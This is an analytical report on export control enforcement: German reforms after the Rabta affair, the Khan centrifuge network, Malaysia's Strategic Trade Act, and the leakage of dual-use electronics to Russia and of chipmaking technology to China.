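Iraq obtained centrifuge designs from German specialists who had worked on the technology in their own country. Inspectors uncovered the centrifuge programme after the 1991 war, but a German court did not convict one of the specialists, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason until 1999.

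The Libyan case involved chemical weapons, which the Australia Group covers and the NSG does not. Imhausen-Chemie helped build a poison gas plant at Rabta while claiming the equipment was for a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. The West German government played down American warnings until the American press published the story around the start of 1989 and made that impossible. In 1990 a court sentenced the head of the company to five years in prison.

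German export law started from the principle that companies may export anything no rule forbids. This suited an economy that depended on machinery exports, but it left prosecutors with weak legal tools. The government and parliament changed most of these tools between 1990 and 1992.

| | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison sentence in ordinary cases | 3 years | 5 years, with more for serious cases |
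| What prosecutors had to prove | The export had harmed security or foreign relations | The export could endanger them |
| What courts could confiscate | The profit | The whole proceeds of the sale |
| Unlisted goods | Generally free to export | Licence required if the exporter knew of certain weapons uses |
| Responsibility inside a company | Often unclear | A named member of senior management |
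| Licensing | A general economics agency | A separate export office with more staff |
| Investigation | Mostly after the offence | Customs investigators could intercept post and calls beforehand |

Parliament also made it a crime for Germans to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if they did the work abroad. This extended the law to consultants who went to the customer to share their knowledge instead of shipping goods.

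The confiscation rule had an important effect on deterrence. The trader in the earlier example buys goods for $1 million and sells them for $1.5 million. If a court can confiscate only the $500,000 profit, a trader who avoids fines and prison loses nothing when caught, so smuggling is profitable on average at any detection rate below 100%. If the court takes the full $1.5 million, a trader who is caught loses the original $1 million. Smuggling then stops being profitable on average once the chance of punishment reaches 0.5/1.5, or 33%, even without a fine or prison sentence.

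Later cases suggest that German authorities used their new powers. In 2003 the company Optronic shipped 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes suitable for centrifuges, which were meant for North Korea but declared as bound for a Chinese aircraft manufacturer. German authorities learned of the deception after the ship left Hamburg, and they arranged for the tubes to be unloaded in Egypt. A court sent the company's owner to prison the following year. In 2013 a court in Hamburg convicted four men of supplying valves for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, partly through Turkey and Azerbaijan.

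These cases are good evidence of more enforcement effort, but they also prove that illegal exports continued, and they do not show how much those exports fell. The Arak case is especially weak evidence of improvement, because some of the valves had reached Iran before the police acted. It is more persuasive that the authorities discovered much of what they prosecuted in these later cases through their own investigators or intelligence work, whereas in the Rabta case they had resisted information from an ally.

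The effects of capacity and willingness also cannot be separated in Germany's improvement. The government increased its capacity by hiring staff and passing laws, but it did so because a scandal had made it more willing to enforce controls. The old licensing agency could have asked many more questions than it did about a pharmaceutical plant for Hong Kong. A government that adopted the same laws without a scandal might have used them much less.

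Albright and colleagues report that trafficking cases still show some NSG members implementing and enforcing their laws far better than others. Khan's network used several members at once.

### The Khan network

Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme, buying many of the parts from European companies. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

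From the late 1980s Khan and his associates also sold centrifuge technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya placed the largest order, for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. This was more than Khan's laboratory could supply, so the network divided the work among companies in several countries. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, coordinated much of it.

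The table covers the main countries involved in the Libyan order. "NPT only" means the state belonged to the treaty but not to the NSG.

| Country | Part in the network | Membership at the time | Export control law at the time | Convictions there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Centrifuges, parts and designs from Khan's laboratory | Neither | Partial rules, with a comprehensive act in 2004 | None. The president pardoned Khan |
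| United Arab Emirates | Dubai companies placed orders and forwarded parts | NPT only | No comprehensive law until 2007 | None known |
| Malaysia | Aluminium centrifuge parts | NPT only | No comprehensive law until 2010 | None. Police held Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
| Turkey | Motors and power supplies | NPT, and NSG from 2000 | Licensing of nuclear and related dual-use goods | None known |
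| South Africa | Pipework for moving gas through the centrifuges | NPT, and NSG from 1995 | Act of 1993 on weapons of mass destruction | Two engineers, in 2007 and 2008, with suspended prison terms |
| Switzerland | Engineers who supplied parts and supervised production | NPT and NSG | Goods control act of 1996 | Three members of one family, in 2012 |
| Germany | An engineer who arranged the South African work | NPT and NSG | The reformed law | One, in 2008 |

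The network operated in all seven countries, even though six were parties to the NPT and four of them also belonged to the NSG. Part of the reason is that a buyer who needs precise motors or vacuum pipework has to go where companies can make them, and many of those countries are NSG members.

The NSG's notices of refused licences were also of little use against this kind of buyer. The network avoided applying for licences by naming false end users and describing its parts as ordinary industrial goods, so governments had no refusals to report. Because the network split its order across countries, an official who opened a crate might see only some motors or a length of pipe.

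National enforcement also failed to find the network. American and British intelligence had been following it, and in October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The German shipping company and the German and Italian governments cooperated. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes, and the documents it handed over exposed many of the suppliers. South African police then found the pipework still packed in eleven shipping containers.

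The states differed most in whether their courts later convicted anyone. Courts did so in three of the four NSG members and in none of the three countries outside the group. A simple explanation is that prosecutors in South Africa, Switzerland and Germany could charge people with offences that did not clearly exist in Malaysia or the Emirates. But Turkey, the fourth member, also had such laws and convicted no one, so the laws alone were not sufficient.

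Even successful prosecutions were slow and often lenient. The South African engineers pleaded guilty and served no prison time beyond their custody before the plea. The Swiss case took eight years from the first arrest to the verdict, partly because members of the family had been helping the CIA and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the investigation's files. The Swiss defendants had often served their sentences by the time the court imposed them. A supplier who looked only at these outcomes would not have feared the expected penalty much, although years of investigation and custody are also a burden.

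### How Malaysia came to pass its Strategic Trade Act

Scomi Precision Engineering, a company near Kuala Lumpur, made the Malaysian parts under a contract worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million). According to the Malaysian police, it produced 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, one of the three Swiss engineers later convicted, supervised production at the factory.

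The affair embarrassed Prime Minister Abdullah Badawi, whose son was a major shareholder in Scomi's parent company. The police cleared the company of knowing what the parts were for. When President George W. Bush named Malaysia in a speech about the network in February 2004, the Malaysian government objected. It did not pass an export control law in response to American calls for tighter controls, but it did accept American customs officers at its main ports that year under a container-screening programme.

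Resolution 1540 required Malaysia to adopt such controls from April 2004, but parliament did not pass a comprehensive law until 2010. The government had little incentive to act sooner. No neighbour was threatening Malaysia with nuclear weapons, and officials feared licensing would deter investors and slow the country's ports. Malaysia was also sceptical of rules it associated with rich suppliers.

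Malaysia seems to have reconsidered for two reasons. It stood to gain political and economic benefits from other countries, above all the United States, which also provided training and advice. In addition, Najib Razak, who became prime minister in April 2009, wanted a closer relationship with Washington. The lower house passed the Strategic Trade Bill in April 2010, the month Najib attended President Barack Obama's Nuclear Security Summit, and Obama congratulated him on the bill.

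The Act requires permits for the export, transit and transshipment of listed goods, and it also covers brokers. A catch-all provision applies to unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons programmes. The Act provides for long prison terms and fines of millions of ringgit. A secretariat in the trade ministry coordinates the system. Malaysia wrote the law without joining the NSG and took its control list largely from the European Union's. In 2025 the government used the Act to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

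On paper, Malaysia moved from a law that hardly addressed the Scomi contract to one that would cover every stage of it. An exporter would need a permit for listed centrifuge parts, and an official could use the catch-all to stop parts made to just below the listed specification. But it would still be hard to disprove Scomi's claim that it believed it was serving the oil industry. When a manufacturer has been deceived, the Act works only if someone asks why a trading company in Dubai needs thousands of precisely machined aluminium cylinders.

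There is much less public evidence about enforcement. Seven years after the Act, Malaysia still scored below expectations in Conroy's dissertation, though his measures cover what the government had put in place rather than what customs officers did at the ports. Few details of prosecutions are public, which could mean that there is little illegal trade, that the authorities seldom detect it, or that they settle cases quietly.

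Malaysia's attitude to other controls suggests that a UN mandate has some influence on its government. In May 2024, when American officials visited to discuss the movement of Iranian oil through Malaysian waters, the home minister said that Malaysia recognises only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. A Malaysian official can cite Resolution 1540 to justify nuclear controls, but needs another justification for a control that rests on American policy alone. This supports a modest version of the membership view, that an obligation may make it politically easier for a government to act, even if it does not determine when the government acts.

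### What larger datasets and recent cases add

The Khan network is famous because it was unusual. Starks's dataset of published export violations gives a broader picture, with more than 800 American cases between 2007 and 2022. He recorded the countries that goods passed through as well as their final destinations, then used a statistical network model to find which countries were more likely to be connected by illicit transfers of dual-use goods.

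Geographical proximity and a country's integration into the world economy affected the likelihood of involvement. There was also mixed evidence that countries belonging to more supplier regimes were more likely to *receive* illicit dual-use goods. This seems to contradict the membership view, but members also import more high technology and may attract less suspicion from licensing officers. A trafficker might therefore send goods to a company in a trusted country first to avoid attention. Because all the cases come from American enforcement, the pattern may also reflect where American investigators look and which governments share information with them.

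Neither export licences nor regime membership addresses criminal trafficking in nuclear materials. In January 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom American prosecutors called a leader in the Japanese criminal underworld, pleaded guilty in New York to trafficking such materials from Myanmar. He had offered uranium to an undercover agent and the agent's associate, who posed as an Iranian general. Thai authorities helped seize samples, and an American laboratory found uranium and weapons-grade plutonium in them.

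The prosecutors said the material came from the leader of an armed group that controlled territory in Myanmar. Myanmar has been introducing trade controls since 2016 but has not been able to make them a priority, according to a chapter in Pryor and Fujii's volume. Even a well-funded licensing office would have had little effect in an area the government did not control. The case shows that somebody was willing to sell and that undercover agents could find him, but it is weak evidence about leakage to real weapons programmes because the only buyer was fictitious.

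### How much a few countries can prove

The Khan case led to convictions in three of four members and none of three outsiders, but chance could explain this contrast. If membership had nothing to do with convictions, there would still be a 4/35 probability, or about 11%, that all three countries with convictions were members. A conviction in Turkey or an acquittal in Switzerland would also have changed the contrast considerably.

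Studying more countries would help, but serious cases are so rare that a study would need many countries. Suppose that over a decade 20% of capable states and 40% of weak ones have a serious nuclear export violation. With 20 states in each group, a researcher would expect violations in four capable states and eight weak ones. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. Even if every violation came to light, the study would need about 40 states in each group before the expected difference was twice its standard error. There are fewer than 40 capable states outside the NSG to compare with its members.

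The seven countries are in the table because the network used them. Singapore, South Korea and Brazil had companies that could have made some of the same parts, and a proper test of enforcement would require finding out why the network gave them little or none of the work. Perhaps their inspectors deterred it, or perhaps Khan's associates had no contacts there. Personal contacts mattered a great deal, as several of the European suppliers had known Khan since the 1970s.

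Comparing a single country at different times avoids some of these problems, because its industry and geography stay much the same. Germany had the same NSG commitments in 1990, when its reforms began, as in 1988, and Malaysia had the same duty under Resolution 1540 in 2010 as in 2005. These unchanged obligations cannot by themselves explain why each government acted when it did. Administrative capacity cannot easily explain the timing either, since neither country suddenly became able to write a law. In both countries, doing nothing had become more politically damaging or acting had become more rewarding, as had happened in Japan after the Toshiba scandal.

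These cases are fairly good evidence that signing is not enough, and they suggest that willingness matters more than a simple enforcement view allows. But all three governments came under American pressure and depended on American goodwill or trade. The same scandal might have produced no reform in a country without that pressure and dependence, and Pakistan's pardon for Khan shows that even an ally of the United States could refuse to prosecute the central figure. There are no estimates of leakage before and after reform for any of the reformers, so the cases are much better evidence of when states tighten their controls than of how many illegal shipments the new controls prevent.

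## Chips bound for Russia: what distinguished the transit countries

There are too few serious nuclear smuggling cases to compare many countries. But restricted electronics reach Russia every month, and since 2022 dozens of governments have had to decide whether to let them through.

### What the coalition restricted

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other partners restricted exports of chips and other components that the Russian military needs. No treaty required them to do this. Russia could veto action in the UN Security Council and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), so the partners worked outside both bodies. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, lists twelve members of this coalition, counting the EU as one.

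The coalition's main list covers 50 types of "common high priority" goods in six tiers. Integrated circuits make up the top tier because Russian precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia does not produce them, and few companies elsewhere do. Lower tiers include wireless equipment, navigation devices, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. Many goods that Russia's military needs are ordinary commercial products that were on no control list before the war, so only catch-all controls applied to them. A chain of resellers can easily hide the real buyer.

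A Hong Kong trader who resells a restricted chip to Russia can break American law without breaking local law. According to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026), Hong Kong's government has said it will enforce only UN sanctions. The UN has imposed none over the invasion of Ukraine because Russia can veto them.

### How the goods still arrived

Direct sales from the coalition have almost disappeared, so Russian buyers now rely on other suppliers and on resellers. Before the war, Russia bought most of its top-tier chips from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Purchases jumped to $63 million that December, apparently because buyers were stockpiling. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, though it sells less than the Dutch suppliers did. Risinger and colleagues think some of these chips are Western products resold at a markup.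 StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) adds that Russians can set up companies there with few restrictions, and that differences between the EU's export rules for Hong Kong and for mainland China created more loopholes.

Machine tools have taken similar routes. OCCRP's *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms* describes Italian-made lathes that reached Russia through Turkey.

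An even simpler method is to declare goods as bound for a country on the far side of Russia and unload them on the way. In *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025) estimate that around half of the EU's "abnormal" exports were sent through Russia and never reached the neighbouring economy named as their destination. Better customs inspections in that economy would therefore not have stopped them.

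Not all of Russia's new imports are leakage. Chinese factories have replaced nearly all of the coalition's former sales of static converters (parts for power supplies), and a Chinese company that sells its own design to Russia may not breach any coalition control. Processor imports are more suspicious because their growth came from Hong Kong, which is mainly a re-export centre.

### High scores among Russia's suppliers

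In the 2023/2024 Peddling Peril Index, Albright and colleagues examine 32 countries with a role in supplying Russia:

- BIS named 18 of them in June 2022 as common transshipment points for goods bound for Russia or Belarus.
- Estonia, Finland and Latvia were additional transit routes.
- Austria, Canada, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States made dual-use goods that ended up in Russian military programmes.
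- Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria supplied arms or other military equipment.

The 32 countries average 767 points out of 1,300, compared with 579 worldwide, although a simple version of the enforcement view would predict low scores for this group. Without the four arms suppliers, the average is 860. BIS's 18 transshipment points average 776 and exceed the world average in all five parts of the index. Only China, with 578 points, and Nicaragua, with 462, score below the overall world average.

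NSG membership is no better a predictor of compliance. Of the 32 countries that had a role in supplying Russia, 18 belong to the NSG, which is 38% of the group's 47 members other than Russia. Only 14 of the 152 countries and territories outside the group, or 9%, had such a role. The gap is smaller for BIS's transshipment points, which include 7 of the 47 members (15%) and 11 of the 152 outsiders (7%).

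Exposure to the electronics trade is a much more plausible explanation for this difference than NSG membership, which would have to roughly quadruple a country's chance of helping to supply Russia. Seven of the 18 members are among the 32 countries because their companies made the goods. Several of the other members, such as China, Turkey and Mexico, handle far more electronics than most countries outside the group.

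The comparisons also count countries rather than shipments, so Nicaragua counts as much as China, which now supplies about three quarters of Russia's reported imports of high-priority goods. A fairer test would use leakage rates, which the index does not measure.

The index's enforcement scores also do not identify which transit governments would cooperate. China, Taiwan and Turkey all received less than half of the available points for enforcement, but only Taiwan adopted controls similar to the American ones.

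### Countries that adopted the controls

Alignment with US controls on Russia distinguishes the transit countries much better than membership or total scores do. Albright and colleagues reproduce an American list of 38 partners that have committed to controls on Russia and Belarus substantially similar to those of the United States. Of the 18 transshipment points BIS named, only Taiwan is on the list, and it acted after BIS had named it.

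The table compares the index's 200 countries and territories, leaving out the United States, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

| Group | Number | Named by BIS as transshipment points |
|---|---|---|
| NSG members with similar controls | 36 | 0 |
| NSG members without them | 8 | 7 |
| Non-members with similar controls | 2 | 1 |
| Non-members without them | 150 | 10 |

All NSG members have accepted the same nuclear guidelines, but BIS named seven of the eight that did not adopt the controls, all except Argentina, and none of the 36 that did.

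However, BIS's choice of which countries to list may explain part of this contrast. Most partners had introduced their controls months before BIS published the list, so officials knew which governments were cooperating and had diplomatic reasons not to embarrass them. Counting Estonia, Finland and Latvia as transit routes raises the partners' share from 0 to 3 of 36, or 8%, which is still far below seven of eight.

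Trade data, which do not depend on BIS's choices, also support the contrast. Turkey is the largest route for European military goods that still reach Russia, De La Feld reports in *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (2026), citing a study by the ifo Institute, a German economic research institute. According to osna.fm's *EU Military Goods Still Reach Russia via Third Countries, Study Finds*, 36% of these goods pass through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the United Arab Emirates. Together the four account for 85% of the flow, and none is on the American list of partners.

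Risinger and colleagues count Singapore as a coalition member because it has imposed export controls on Russia, although it is not on the American list. Their definition of alignment puts two of BIS's 18 transshipment points in the coalition, rather than the one on the American list.

Coalition members also have problems with their own exporters. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden depended more on the Russian market than other members did. Companies there were generally slower to leave it and more likely to redirect sales to Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union, which include Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* describes a surge in exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus that is far too large for local demand to explain, with Germany and Italy contributing the most.

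In a later, more cautious edition of the KSE tracker, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find little evidence that the coalition rerouted its former sales through the customs union at scale. Network equipment is one exception, mainly because Sweden, the United States and Latvia sold more of it to the customs union. The Netherlands, once Russia's main supplier of this equipment, did not. All four countries restrict sales to Russia, so adopting the control does not by itself prevent suspicious sales to Russia's neighbours.

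### Whether adopting a control changes anything

Adopting sanctions gives customs officers in a transit country a legal ground to stop goods bound for Russia. Roman Steblivskyi of the Economic Security Council of Ukraine told OCCRP that the absence of sanctions makes it far easier for companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to buy and re-export such goods.

But governments that adopted the controls were also more opposed to the invasion, and many would have discouraged the trade anyway. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, found that Russia-friendly countries were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia after the war began. Western allies also exported more of these goods to the friendly countries. Political alignment may therefore have influenced which countries became transit routes, apart from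 any effect of the controls.

Taiwan comes closest to separating the two effects, because its policy changed during the war. It reported substantial exports of high-priority goods to Russia until early 2023 and eventually curbed them. This is what one would expect if the control worked, although political pressure and companies' fear for their reputations could also have contributed. Taiwan's role has not completely ended. *Private Sector Compliance* (2026), a set of training slides from the Stockholm School of Economics, still lists Taiwan as a circumvention hub that companies should watch, alongside China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates.

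Governments outside the coalition have different reasons for allowing the trade. *A game of cat and mouse* (2025), a report by the Polish government-funded research centre OSW, distinguishes states that may help Russia for ideological reasons, such as Iran, North Korea and China, from those that do it for profit, such as Turkey. Outside pressure should work better on states motivated by profit, because it can make the trade unprofitable without changing their view of the war.

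### The threat to foreign banks

In December 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military industry. Such secondary sanctions punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, even if those dealings are legal in their own countries.

Banks are vulnerable to this threat because many need access to dollars. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from payments for Russian buyers and $500 million from business that requires dollar access. If it would lose that business for a year under sanctions, a 0.2% chance of being sanctioned means an expected loss of $1 million, as much as it earns from the Russian payments. The traders who buy the chips may have little to lose from sanctions, but they need a bank to process their payments.

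In 2007, after the exposure of the Khan network, the Commerce Department had used a different threat against transit countries: a draft rule that would have imposed stricter licensing on "destinations of diversion concern". Albright and colleagues report that the department never had to finalise the rule, because the targeted countries created export control systems. The Emirates passed its first comprehensive export control law that year. The bank threat can work more quickly because it does not require a new law in the transit country.

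Indian exports to Russia are the clearest evidence that it did. Each month in 2023, Russia imported roughly $1 million to $10 million worth of discrete electronic components, navigation equipment and other goods in the same tier from India. These imports reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter with a thinly veiled warning about such payments. In September, imports fell to $7 million, 95% less than in August.

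The timing supports an effect, though imperfectly. The trade grew for months after the December order and peaked in the month after the letter. A warning to particular banks may matter more than a general threat, and orders already under way could explain the delay. An unusually large batch of purchases in August could also have exaggerated the fall. Risinger and colleagues treat the episode mainly as an example of American power, but also mention efforts by Russia and India to balance their growing trade.

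Broader evidence is consistent with this. In *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues estimate that the EU's bans raised trade costs by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would. Exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level, which they attribute to stronger enforcement and political pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024. But the EU was tightening its own bans at the same time, so the bank threat cannot explain the whole decline.

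### The main routes before and after the threat

Results for individual transit countries are more mixed. The table combines the KSE and ifo figures with early wartime trade data from IUMI's *Navigating sanctions evasion* and S&P Global (2024), and with EU estimates for Kyrgyzstan from bne IntelliNews' *EU targets Kyrgyzstan in first use of new sanctions tool*.

| Route | Before the threat | Newest evidence |
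|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose by 60% early in the war | Carries 36% of the EU military goods that still reach Russia |
| United Arab Emirates | Supplied about 5% of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023 | Carries 10% of those EU goods, but does not report product-level trade data to the UN |
| Hong Kong | Became Russia's main source of top-tier chips | Carries 16% of those EU goods and remains important for chips |
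| Kazakhstan | Imports of American-made chips rose from almost nothing in 2021 to a surge in 2022 and 2023 | No product-level figures after February 2024 |
| Kyrgyzstan | Belonged to a region where imports rose far beyond local demand | Re-exports of certain EU goods to Russia in early to late 2025 were 1,200% above the pre-war level |

The ifo shares show how the remaining trade is divided, not its size, so Turkey's 36% could be a share of a much smaller flow than before. The purchases that supply this route are also hard to interpret. OSW's *Data under the lens* (2025) reports that European exports of tapered bearings to Turkey were 37% higher by volume in 2024 than in 2021, but Turkey's own large manufacturing industry also uses bearings.

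Kyrgyzstan is the strongest evidence that the threat to banks did not end the trade. In the first ten months of 2025, its imports of certain goods from the EU were 800% above the pre-war level. In April 2026 the EU used its anti-circumvention tool for the first time, restricting sales of certain machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) cites a "systematic and persistent failure" by Kyrgyzstan to prevent re-exports. The Kyrgyz foreign ministry expressed regret and said that it was still in talks with the EU and had answered requests on time, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026).

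Limited capacity may explain part of Kyrgyzstan's record, but the country's score of 712 is well above the world average. Recognising some of the trade also takes little expertise. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* notes that the landlocked country still imports maritime navigation equipment from the EU. The article also describes the EU's October 2025 decision to target eight financial institutions in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, the Emirates and Hong Kong, nearly two years after the American threat.

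China still exported $1.9 billion of high-priority goods to Russia in the first half of 2025, according to SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*. If the threat had made Chinese suppliers much more nervous, they might have demanded higher prices, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Russia pays over China's other customers did not rise immediately after December 2023.

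The premium rose over the war as a whole, doubling in 2023 and reaching about 300% in 2025, when Russia paid roughly four times as much as other customers. This may reflect Russia's lack of alternatives more than the risk of sanctions, and differences in quality could account for some of it. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war.

### How much of the decline is real

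Estimates of Russia's total imports depend heavily on whose records researchers use. An earlier KSE study used transaction-level Russian trade data and found that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*. The newer trackers use exports reported by Russia's trading partners and find that imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half for an extended period.

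Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that partner reports miss a meaningful part of the trade, and that China and Hong Kong are probably among the main sources of the gap. Russia stopped publishing product-level data in 2022, and the unofficial transaction records became incomplete after 2023. These gaps make it especially hard to compare total imports before and after the threat to banks.

The threat may also have made the statistics less reliable, because it gave countries a stronger reason to hide their trade. If a country exports $100 million of goods to Russia and stops reporting half of it, its recorded exports fall by 50% even though it ships the same amount. According to Kharon, a sanctions data company, Kyrgyzstan reported $4.8 billion in trade with China in one year, while China recorded nearly $22 billion in exports to Kyrgyzstan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the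 true figure lies between the two and that the Kyrgyz government is trying to cover up smuggling to Russia.

Other errors would make evasion look larger than it is. In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) checked whether countries that imported a product from the EU also exported it to Russia. China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea increased their exports of comparable goods, but he found only limited evidence of roundabout trade in EU products. Matching product codes also doesn't distinguish a resold German component from a similar Chinese one.

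### Whose willingness changed

India's customs service can hardly have gained much capacity between August and September 2024, so the sudden fall in India's exports is good evidence that outside pressure can reduce trade while capacity stays about the same. But the pressure fell on banks. As with the American threats over trade with Iran, it may have reduced attempts at diversion without making the government more willing to stop them.

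Malaysia may be a similar case. Russia's imports from Malaysia, mostly bearings, optical parts and similar goods, peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and stayed below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The Malaysian government had said only months before the peak that it recognised no sanctions except those of the UN. The timing of the fall fits pressure on banks or companies, but there is no equivalent of the Indian letter to connect the fall to such pressure. Thailand's exports to Russia rose instead, to a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which it had reported data.

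Kazakhstan faces pressure from both Russia and the West. It has told the EU and the United States that it respects their sanctions, but it also belongs to a customs union with Russia in which goods move with few restrictions. Risinger and colleagues report that American warnings changed behaviour in Central Asia too. Without recent Kazakh trade figures, it is hard to know whether the trade ended, moved to neighbours such as Kyrgyzstan or disappeared from the statistics.

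## AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China

The governments that restricted exports to Russia mostly agreed that Russia should not get the goods. Fewer governments share the American aim of keeping advanced computing from China, which is the largest trading partner of many countries that make or handle the equipment. American controls on this trade are therefore a good test of how states that can enforce export controls treat one written by another government.

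### The American rules in brief

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then sold versions to China that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the data threshold and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. Exporters still needed no licence to send these chips to Singapore or Malaysia, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another restricted country.

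The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. BIS required licences for chipmaking tools bound for Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory, and it barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it reversed course. In December President Donald Trump cleared the much more powerful H200 for sale in China.

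### How the Netherlands and Japan aligned

American companies make many, but not all, of the tools in a chip factory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML and Nikon of Japan make the best machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light. Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in several other kinds of tool. Without Dutch and Japanese help, the American rules would have cost American companies sales and left China with other suppliers.

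The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment in March, and they took effect in July. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

All three countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its decisions need consensus, and Russia is also a member and can block them. The Netherlands instead used a provision of European Union law that lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds, while Japan amended its own regulations. Wassenaar had helped earlier because its list already covered extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence to sell them to China, and the Dutch government had withheld one since 2019.

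Enforcement capacity cannot explain the timing of the 2023 controls, because the Netherlands and Japan had capable licensing offices long before. American pressure is a better explanation. Both governments rely on the United States for defence, and Japan also had its own reasons to worry about China's military. The United States could threaten to apply its law to foreign tools that contained American parts or technology. In October 2023 it applied it to some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, and a year later the Dutch government took over that licensing. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted Dutch and Japanese exports because those countries had their own controls. A government that aligned its controls with American ones could therefore keep making the licensing decisions for its own companies.

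Countries' controls on chipmaking equipment are not fully aligned. A 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on China found that the differences let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that their American competitors could not supply. In July 2026, Rep. Young Kim was still asking BIS about the status of aligning equipment controls with other countries (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026).

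### What China bought before and after

China's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose sharply after the controls began. The table combines figures from the industry association SEMI and from ASML.

| Year | China's spending on chipmaking equipment | China's share of ASML's system sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $28 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | About $37 billion | 29% |
| 2024 | About $50 billion | 41% |

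Most of the equipment behind this growth was legal to sell, so the growth is not evidence of large-scale leakage. Chinese factories bought many older tools for making ordinary chips, and they had good reason to stock up before the rules tightened further. ASML could also still deliver some advanced machines under existing licences until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 33% in 2025.

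Factories can also use the older machines to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several steps, though this is slower and wastes more chips. In 2023 the Chinese technology company Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made this way. ASML could obey every Dutch rule while its earlier sales helped China do what the American rules aimed to prevent. Some stakeholders argue that controls may also encourage China to develop its own technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

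Lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than chips. An advanced one weighs more than 100 tonnes, has only a few possible buyers, and needs the maker's engineers to install and maintain it. The maker therefore usually knows where its machines are, which helps enforcement unless the maker itself is violating the controls.

### The Applied Materials settlement

In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS about $252 million over sales to SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020. The company had shipped ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, from Massachusetts to its subsidiary in South Korea, which assembled them and sent them on to China without the required licence. BIS counted 56 shipments in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of BIS,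 describes the case as illegal transshipment.

South Korea belongs to all four supplier regimes and has capable agencies. But it had not adopted the American restriction on SMIC, so its customs officers had no obvious reason to stop the machines. This fits the exposure and interest view better than the other two views. The violation began in the United States, where the government fully supported the control.

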